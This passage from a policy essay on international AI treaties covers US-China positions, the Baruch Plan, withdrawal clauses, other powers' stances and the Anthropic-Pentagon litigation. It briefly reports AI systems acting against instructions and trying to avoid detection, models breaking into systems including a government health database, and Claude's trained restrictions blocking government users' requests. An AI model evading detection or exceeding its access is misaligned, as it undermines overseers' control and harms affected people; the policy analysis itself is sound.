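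Chinese officials may also feel less need for a treaty because they trust their own power to contain a rogue AI. Beijing could respond by switching it off, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Trump has similar faith in the Justice Department, though the Chinese state is probably better equipped to act on it. But switching off a Chinese data centre would not stop copies of the system running in other countries.

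Not everyone in China accepts the containment argument. Finke notes that leading AI figures from both countries have signed a 2023 statement that ranks the risk from AI alongside nuclear war. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Western scientists in Beijing to call for red lines, including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants the two countries to see the risk as shared, and the Qiushi essay of November 2026 concluded that no country can manage the dangers alone. These writers differ from the official line more on the danger of AI than on American motives. Someone who fears uncontrolled AI can also think that export controls are meant to hold China back, and then the order in which the two sides make concessions matters a great deal.

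### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed the kind of international authority it now rejects. In June 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, of which it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. A state that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

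Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. The two plans shared the goal of a world without atomic bombs but put the steps in opposite orders.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | All countries accept the authority, including its inspectors and its control of mines and plants | All countries promise not to make or use atomic bombs |
| Next | The authority starts work, with no veto on punishment | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
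| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining knowledge | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the powers work out international controls |
| Veto on punishment | Abolished | Kept |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its attempt to build a bomb while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The United States would also have had a strong influence on deciding when the system was working well enough for American disarmament. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have been in much the same position as before, except that they would have known where the Soviet mines and plants were.

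Gromyko objected to the inspections as interference in the Soviet economy. He also told the Security Council in March 1947 that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority on the proposed controlling body. His concern was realistic, since America's friends outnumbered Moscow's in the UN at the time. When the commission voted on the plan at the end of 1946, ten members supported it, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

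The American government valued its autonomy just as much. President Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to do roughly that, destroying its bombs before anyone had a reliable way to find a Soviet one.

But a fairer order might not have been enough. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, and historians still argue over whether he would have accepted any plan that stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

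The first three premises of the autonomy objection fit this case well. The bomb did affect a state's ability to decide on its own security, and the authority would have taken over a large part of that decision. But refusing did not give Moscow full control over its security. By the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the survival of each country's cities depended on decisions made in the other's capital. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Ten years later, when the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force of its own, the two governments signed SALT I, which had no international authority and took effect for both on the same day.

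The United States leads in AI, as it once did in nuclear weapons, and a proposal can easily repeat the Baruch Plan's sequence unintentionally. Amodei asked Washington to tighten limits on China's access to chips while negotiating a slowdown. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, the best of which are American, while its ceiling stopped Chinese developers from training models as good. An agreement that Beijing could accept would probably have to divide the concessions into small simultaneous steps, so that neither side would be much worse off if the other stopped halfway. For instance, each government could open one data centre to inspection at a time, starting on the same day.

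China might also wait until it is nearly equal to the United States before it accepts limits, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. That wait took over 20 years. The world avoided nuclear war during it, though Kennedy's estimate suggests that this was partly luck.

### What refusing a limit can cost

The main reply to the autonomy objection is that states can lose decisions to AI companies and AI systems as well as to treaties. At the Security Council's September 2025 meeting on AI, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked governments not to cede human and national sovereignty to AI companies "or the models they deploy" (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). A year later, António Guterres told the General Assembly that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals". *At the UN and in Washington,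 Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) also quotes Sam Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI" because it might move too fast for people to follow.

Guterres's complaint supports regulation more than a treaty. If companies have too much power over a government, that government can pass a law. Washington and Beijing can both control their own developers, so preferring national rules is a reasonable answer to this part of the problem.

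National law works less well against accidents that cross borders. Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council in September 2026 that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He also said that no single country could contain the risks (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Borenstein says the UN's science report warns of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

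Hypothetical figures can illustrate how much a government could do alone. Suppose American developers have an 8% chance each year of causing an accident that gravely harms both countries, and Chinese developers, whose systems are less advanced, have a 2% chance. Over five years, the chance of at least one such accident is about 40%.

| What governments do | Chance of an accident within five years |
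|---|---|
| Neither removes its risk | 40% |
| China alone removes its risk | 34% |
| The United States alone removes its risk | 10% |
| Both remove their risk | 0% |

In this example the United States can remove most of the danger without China's consent. That partly supports Trump's view that the country can look after itself, but only if its own rules are strict enough. China's position is worse because most of the danger to it comes from laboratories it doesn't govern. A Chinese official who cares about strategic autonomy therefore has a good reason to want a limit that binds American companies, and that reason gets stronger as their systems become more advanced. As Chinese developers catch up, the United States comes to depend more on China's restraint too.

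A race can also narrow a government's choices before anything goes wrong. Suppose a government wants six months to test a new military system but expects its rival to deploy a similar one in two. It could legally take the six months, but few defence ministers would. If the rival faces the same pressure, both may deploy a system sooner than either would have chosen. A limit that gave each side the full six months would restrict what they could legally do, but would make it more practical for them to finish testing.

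This reply assumes that AI is dangerous enough to justify a limit and that the other side will keep to it. A government would gain little by accepting the limit if it thinks the risk of an accident is close to zero or expects its rival to cheat. CSIS reports that Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation", so the reply is unlikely to persuade him.

### Treaties with a way out

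A second reply is that a government can take back most of what it gives up in a treaty, because nearly all treaties let the parties withdraw. Finke surveyed the withdrawal terms of weapons and environmental agreements, and the table lists the terms of seven.

| Agreement | Duration | How a party can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
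| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | If extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | Nobody has left, but Russia admitted a violation |
| START (1991, long-range nuclear weapons) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | Later treaties replaced it |
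| New START (2010) | 10 years, with up to five more | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, 12 months' notice, but not during a war | Nobody has left, but no nuclear power has joined |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Unlimited | After three years, with one year's notice | The United States has given notice twice |

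None of the agreements Finke examined includes a condition, such as the danger passing, that would end it. They mostly set out what happens if a state wants to leave early. In practice, the departing state decides which "extraordinary events" justify leaving. When President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and Russia could not stop him. North Korea used the equivalent clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members still don't accept that it has left.

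An AI treaty without a withdrawal clause could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the parties can agree to end a treaty at any time. One party can also ask to leave if an unforeseen change in circumstances that were essential to its consent has radically transformed its obligations. Finke thinks this could happen if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

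Finke recommends a five-year term for a ceiling on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which the ceiling could rise, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke considers this right important because governments may change their minds about AI much faster than about most subjects, and a government that could not leave might break the agreement.

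Four months is also the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the members could give notice when an outsider began building and be free to resume development by the time it finished. In another study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less, so four months would be short but not unusual. If no outsider could plausibly reach the frontier, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

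### What an exit clause costs

The easier an agreement is to leave, the less each party can rely on it. Suppose the United States and China each have a 10% chance every year of deciding to withdraw, perhaps because of an election or a crisis over Taiwan. The chance that both are still in the agreement after five years is about 35%. If each has a 5% chance every year, it is about 60%. A government that has to close laboratories and dismiss researchers to comply will want the agreement to be more likely to last.

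An end date causes problems of its own. Finke points out that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use its last months to prepare. A ceiling on training doesn't stop them from buying chips, putting up buildings and planning the forbidden run, so the agreement could end with a sudden burst of development. Because the end date is known, they could also plan when to start lobbying governments against renewal.

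A longer notice period would make a hasty exit less likely and give the other parties more warning, but it would also hold them to the ceiling for longer while an outsider caught up. Japan's two-year notice in 1934 gave the naval powers time to hold another conference, which failed. Four months would barely give diplomats time to find out what the departing government wanted. Negotiators could set two periods, a short one for withdrawals prompted by an outsider nearing the ceiling and a long one for all others. They would then need a way to agree that an outsider was close.

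States have seldom used their right to leave treaties, which is somewhat reassuring, and keeping that right can encourage them to leave openly rather than cheat. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while violating it, which was worse for the other members than an open departure would have been. A state that gives notice at least warns its rivals, and under a ceiling on AI training, all the parties can resume training above the limit on the same day, with the gap between them roughly unchanged.

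A right to leave also protects legal sovereignty better than it protects strategic autonomy. If the United States scrapped most of its AI chips to meet a common ceiling, it could legally withdraw in four months but might need years to replace them. China could withdraw just as easily, but could then find that nobody would sell it the chips it needed to exceed the ceiling. Both could avoid this problem by switching chips off and storing them instead of scrapping them. Each would then have to monitor the other's stored chips, because they could also be used for a breakout.

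## The other powers and the fear of a two-power bargain

Washington and Beijing could set a treaty's exit terms without giving the other major powers a say. If the two countries agreed to stop at today's level and used their influence over chip supplies to hold everyone else below it, the countries now behind would stay behind. Staying out would not help them catch up either. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would deny AI chips to any country that refused to join.

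A deal that needs everyone's agreement has the opposite problem, because any one government can block it. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of accepting a given text, whatever the others do. Two governments would both accept it 64% of the time, but all seven major powers (counting France separately from the European Union) only 21% of the time. The government that held out longest could also demand the largest concessions.

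Many more than seven countries want a say. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Countries without frontier developers are also exposed to accidents involving other countries' AI. On the day the Security Council discussed AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

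### India

After independence, India refused to join either the American or the Soviet bloc and judged each dispute separately, a policy known as non-alignment. Its current version, multi-alignment, means working with rival powers at once on different subjects. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, the same week it hosted an AI summit whose declaration China endorsed. Multi-alignment works best while the great powers compete for India's favour. If Washington and Beijing settled the terms for AI between them, India could no longer play one off against the other.

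India's official papers put access to AI ahead of limits on it. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 advise against a separate AI law for now and include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. The declaration from the February summit is voluntary and deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. On autonomous weapons, Indian diplomats have argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the subject belongs in the Geneva talks. Those talks work by consensus, so India can block any rule proposed there.

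India would probably ask for chips first. By early 2026, its public programme had about 38,000 AI processors for a country of more than 1.4 billion people, less than half the equivalent number at Huawei's Horinger site alone. India might also propose measuring equality per person, as it has long insisted on doing for emissions in climate talks. That would entitle it to about four times as much compute as the United States, an advantage that neither a common ceiling nor a proportional cut would give it.

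Some Indian analysts distrust the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, an essay from the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila, calls the comparison partly an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect existing firms. The essay is not an official government statement, but its complaint about AI companies closely resembles the one India made about the nuclear powers in 1968.

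### France, the European Union and Britain

France built its own nuclear weapons partly because President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris. In 1966 he took French forces out of NATO's joint command. In the 2010s, EU leaders adopted a milder version of his doctrine called strategic autonomy, the idea that Europe should be able to act without relying heavily on the United States. President Emmanuel Macron applies this idea to AI.

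France has probably gone further than any other major power in asking for limits on frontier AI. It used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the September meeting. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came after both companies had promised to make their models more secure, and Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident. Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported that he told the meeting AI's abilities must develop in step with people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks.

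Taken literally, this is a demand to slow frontier AI development. Macron asked for less in November. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The opening of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that advanced AI should be safe and also "widely available to all".

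On 3 December Macron called for faster investment in AI so that Europe could keep pace with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). He said Europe had to compete if it did not want to be merely a consumer of American or Chinese technology, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Macron: Europe Must Take Part in the AI Race* (2026). The day before, 16 countries meeting at his palace had announced industrial AI projects worth more than €3 billion. The draft treaty's estimate implies a price of about $31,000 for each H100. At that price, the whole sum would buy roughly 100,000 H100s, not many more than the Horinger site's equivalent in H100s.

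Macron's two positions are more consistent than they seem. A rule that slowed frontier development would mainly slow American companies and give Europe more time to catch up. A low ceiling on training would suit France much less. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The draft treaty would cap training at a tenth of that. It could therefore ban the training of a model that the EU does not presume to pose a systemic risk, and the French company Mistral would have to keep the training computation for new models well below that of the models it already sells.

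António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the EU wanted "the same ambition at international level" as in the AI Act, according to a United Nations transcript. But the Act excludes military AI, which remains the responsibility of the member states. A full agreement would need the EU's signature to bind companies and France's to bind French forces.

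France has accepted some limits on the military use of AI. In 2022 it joined the United States and Britain in promising to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, two years before Biden and Xi reached their understanding in Lima. It has also ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it allows partly autonomous ones under human command. In February 2026, France and Britain signed the A Coruña declaration on military AI, which the United States and China declined to sign.

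In return for joining a US-China agreement, France would probably want a share in running the inspections, reliable access to advanced chips and models, and a promise that inspectors would keep away from its nuclear forces. It has some leverage through the EU, because an agreement that tracked chips would need the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its chipmaking machines to outsiders.

Britain is more comfortable depending on the United States. Its nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles, and in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit statement, which France, India and China signed. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. By September 2026 it had moved closer to France's position. Its foreign secretary told the Security Council that people could enjoy AI's huge benefits only once regulation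 was in place, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Britain's main asset is AISI, which already tests American and Chinese models. It would be more likely to ask for a role in testing than for a larger share of compute.

### Russia

Russia calls its doctrine technological sovereignty. A 2023 government plan defines this as having critical technologies within the country and under national control. Western sanctions have made the goal more urgent and harder to reach, since Russia cannot make advanced AI chips or legally buy them from the American companies that design most of them.

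In September 2025 the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky told the Security Council that trying to outpace rivals with a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" could create existential risks, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. He did not propose a ceiling to stop this race. A year later his colleague Alexander Repkin told the Council the sort of rules Moscow would accept, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Repkin said that human control was the main way to reduce the risks, but that states decide in practice what form it takes. His examples included attacking fewer types of target, limiting where and for how long a system operates, and being able to switch it off in time.

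Repkin also wanted any talks to be between governments, open to all states and based on consensus. These conditions protect Russia well, because consensus gives it a veto, and if every state defines human control for itself, it is hard to accuse Russia of breaking a common standard. He objected to handling the subject in the Security Council because Western countries have too much weight there, although Russia also has a veto in the Council.

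The most constructive part of Repkin's speech concerned autonomous weapons. In early September 2026 the expert group in Geneva had adopted by consensus a report with a working definition of such weapons and measures to ensure human control. Repkin praised the report and said Russia was ready to continue. Russia accepts the definition, though it is not binding, whereas Trump and Xi have not produced even a non-binding definition of "major" military actions.

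Repkin asked for fair and non-discriminatory access to AI technology for all states. For Russia, that would have to include relief from the chip sanctions, which Western governments could hardly grant without reopening their dispute with Moscow over Ukraine. Russia currently has too little compute to threaten a ceiling on frontier training. It could do much more damage to an agreement on military use, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and long experience with drone warfare.

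### The test ban that France and China refused

France and China were once in a position much like India's today, behind two leading powers that had agreed on a limit. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It set the same rule for every country, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowing them underground.

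By the end of 1962 the United States had carried out about 300 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union about 220, mostly above ground. France had carried out six and China none. The two superpowers had already learned a great deal from the kind of test they were giving up, and they had the money and experience to continue underground. France and China refused to sign the treaty. Neither had yet developed hydrogen bombs, which are harder to test underground because the explosions are so large.

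Beijing called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the nuclear monopoly. Its suspicion had some basis. President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to stop China from getting the bomb or would accept American action to do so. Khrushchev did not take this up. Kennedy tried to win France over instead, by offering to discuss help that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle declined.

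China tested its first bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The treaty survived these tests. The original signatories stopped testing above ground, which removed the largest source of radioactive fallout, and more than 100 other countries joined. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China's last test in the atmosphere was in 1980.

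A bargain among the leaders can do a lot of good without the followers, as long as the leaders are causing most of the harm. Fallout from a few French nuclear tests did not undo the benefit of ending hundreds of American and Soviet ones. A US-China pause in frontier training could likewise remove much of the present danger, even if Indian and French developers carried on. But with AI, a single outsider that reached the forbidden level might alone cause the disaster the pause was meant to prevent.

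### The treaty that India refused

India signed the test ban within days. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing in 1954, and India had no tests to give up. But India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington and Moscow presented in 1968. The treaty let countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons, and required all other members to renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance" of obligations between the nuclear powers and everyone else, a principle that India had pressed for.

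India called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because it barred new countries from getting the bomb but put no limit on the arsenals of the five that already had it. India was more immediately worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and had tested its first bomb little more than two years before the treaty's cutoff for recognized nuclear powers.

Most other countries accepted the inequality because they got something in return.

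| Promise | Made by | How well they kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspections | Countries without them | Mostly kept, though Iraq and Libya had secret programmes and North Korea built a bomb |
| To share peaceful nuclear technology | All members able to help | Partly kept. Many countries received reactors, but suppliers tightened their export rules after 1974 |
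| To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | All members, but mainly a demand on the five nuclear powers | Poorly kept. The world's warheads rose from about 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and about 12,000 remain |

Many governments also joined the treaty because they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they resented the great powers' bombs. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American promise of protection. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, so the unequal treaty probably made its members safer, even though the nuclear powers kept their side of it badly.

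India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main nuclear suppliers restricted their exports. In 2008 they exempted India from those restrictions after it agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. India kept its weapons. An Indian negotiator could reasonably conclude that a country that rejects an unequal treaty faces decades of restrictions and then gets better terms.

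The draft AI treaty also sorts countries by date, though less openly. It exempts existing models from the ceiling, so a country that trained a powerful one in time keeps an advantage that others can't legally build for themselves. To win the others over, the leading countries could offer chips and access to their models for medicine, science and business, but inspectors would find it harder to check how these were used than how a reactor was used. The leading countries would also have to promise restraint of their own, and countries that remember the promise of nuclear disarmament would want a deadline.

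Giving everyone a veto has worked no better. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans underground tests as well, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and after 30 years it is still not in force. India objected to being on the list and refused to sign, and the United States and China signed but never ratified.

### China's organisation and Pakistan's warning

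China has offered countries that trail the leaders in AI a forum of their own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is meant to promote "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), 12 Asian and 10 African countries are among the founders, as are Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. No major Western democracy joined.

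The organisation's stated aims include no limit on AI. So far, Beijing has mostly offered help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Even if every place went to the other 28 founders, each country would get about 36 a year.

WAICO could also make it harder for China to strike a deal with the United States alone. Governments that joined to obtain technology would feel betrayed if Beijing then agreed to stop its developers from publishing their strongest models. But if China did want a limit, it would already have a group of countries to recruit.

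Pakistan, another founder, has given the clearest warning against a two-power bargain. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September that humans must limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But he objected to a few countries setting the pace while restrictions held the rest back. Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

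Roytburg quotes Dar's warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" and reads it as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. The warning would apply equally to a joint arrangement in which Beijing helped deny the technology. Pakistan has been denied technology before, since it also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a nuclear bomb despite the export controls.

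Dar's two wishes are hard to satisfy together. Slowing the frontier requires restricting either chips or models, and if poorer countries were exempt, a determined developer could move there. One answer might be to guarantee those countries time on chips in monitored data centres, some of them on their own soil. They could then run AI systems for hospitals and companies without being able to train a forbidden model unnoticed. They would still depend on whoever supplied the chips, so their governments would need a say in when the supplier could cut them off.

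### Whether two powers are enough

There is a good case that the United States and China could start without the other powers. Since 2022 the two have received about 82% of new AI compute, and few other governments could build a frontier system soon. The two could also refuse to sell chips to a country that tried, but they would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and the makers of fast memory. Even a two-power bargain would therefore depend on several governments that had not negotiated it.

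How long an agreement between only two powers would be enough depends on the level of the ceiling. India's 38,000 public processors are not all H100s in one data centre, but if they were, and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in less than a day and one of 10^27 in about two years. If training methods improved threefold each year, Barnett's slowest rate, then after two years India could use the same chips to match the model from the 10^27 run in under three months. It could also buy more chips in the meantime.

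| Limit | Would the United States and China be enough? |
|---|---|
| Training ceiling of 10^27 operations | Perhaps for two or three years, with help from the chip-making countries |
| Training ceiling of 10^24 operations | No. About 1,000 H100s could reach it in four weeks |
| Ban on publishing the strongest models | Largely, but Mistral also publishes models, and nobody can recall those already released |
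| Human control of nuclear decisions | Between the two of them, but seven other countries have nuclear weapons |
| Human approval of air strikes | Only in a war between the two |

Open models shorten the time further. A government that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download a strong one and adapt it for its army or intelligence service. A US-China agreement not to publish such models would cut off the main supply, but other developers could improve the copies already downloaded for much less than it would cost to train a new model from scratch.

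Two powers are thus enough to set a high ceiling but not to maintain it for long. If they wait to invite India or France until that country is close to the ceiling, it will have more to give up and can demand more in return for joining. They would do better to agree early on what each newcomer would get and when.

A treaty can require certain countries to join before it takes effect without giving every country a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other countries. It took effect in 1970 without France, China or India, and France and China joined in 1992. An AI agreement could similarly require the United States, China, the main chip-making countries and a set number of any other countries.

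## State pressure on companies and on other states

A government applies state pressure when it uses its power to make a company or another state accept a limit on AI, or drop one, by threatening to take something away rather than offering something in exchange.

A state puts pressure on a company or another state when it makes that party worse off for refusing its terms. Suppose an army offers a company $200 million for software and the company turns down the terms. If the army simply buys from someone else, the company is where it started, and the two have only failed to reach a bargain. If the army also tells its other suppliers to stop dealing with the company, it has applied pressure. Ordinary regulation can also make a company worse off, but it applies to everyone who does the same thing, and companies can read the rule before they break it. One measure can be both, as when a chip export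 rule regulates the American firm that has to apply for a licence and puts pressure on the country that can't get the chips.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest dispute of this kind so far began over two uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the source for much of its early history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets by itself. These prohibitions were only contractual, as Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

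In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on fighting without human supervision and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to fight unsupervised, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

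Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

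Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had just described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile party, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft contract.

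Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military systems, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
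| Was this punishment for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The government's lawyers had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Their only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was "trust", and their evidence on that point was mostly the company's criticism of the Pentagon. Meanwhile, other agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos in sensitive work.

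The D.C. Circuit majority saw a practical danger in the restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well but thought its motives irrelevant under the 2018 law. Anthropic replied that it had no way to turn off a model already in use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions and could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

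Lin's ruling is more convincing about the government's motives, because officials who truly feared sabotage would not have been close to signing a contract the day after the designation. The appeals court's concern about future versions of the model is reasonable, since they might refuse an order that the current one would carry out. But every company that trains its models to refuse some requests poses the same risk, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

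On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

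### Who should decide on military use

The government mainly argues, on democratic grounds, that an elected president should command the armed forces, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, an officer would have to know which company's software was in which system before giving an order. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibited use, which few governments would want to do during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

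Amodei accepts part of this. In his refusal, he wrote that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument supports the Pentagon buying elsewhere, but it gives little reason to stop other contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lawfare, a website on national security law, wrote that the government does not need extraordinary powers to stop doing business with a vendor.

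Elected officials also have less control over what counts as "lawful" than it may seem. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons, and the main American rule is a Pentagon directive that the defence secretary can rewrite. "Any lawful use" therefore largely means any use the secretary allows. If Congress wrote the two prohibitions into law, elected officials would be deciding the matter, and Anthropic would no longer need to insist on them.

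Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the two things Anthropic prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement, as Bessent described it nine months later, is close to what Anthropic had asked for in its contract. The Pentagon objected less to the limits themselves than to letting someone else enforce them, and a foreign government that asked for the same limits in a treaty could expect at least as much resistance.

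### OpenAI's contract

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon instead. It published parts of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use its systems for all lawful purposes, as Hegseth had demanded. The contract also states that the systems will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

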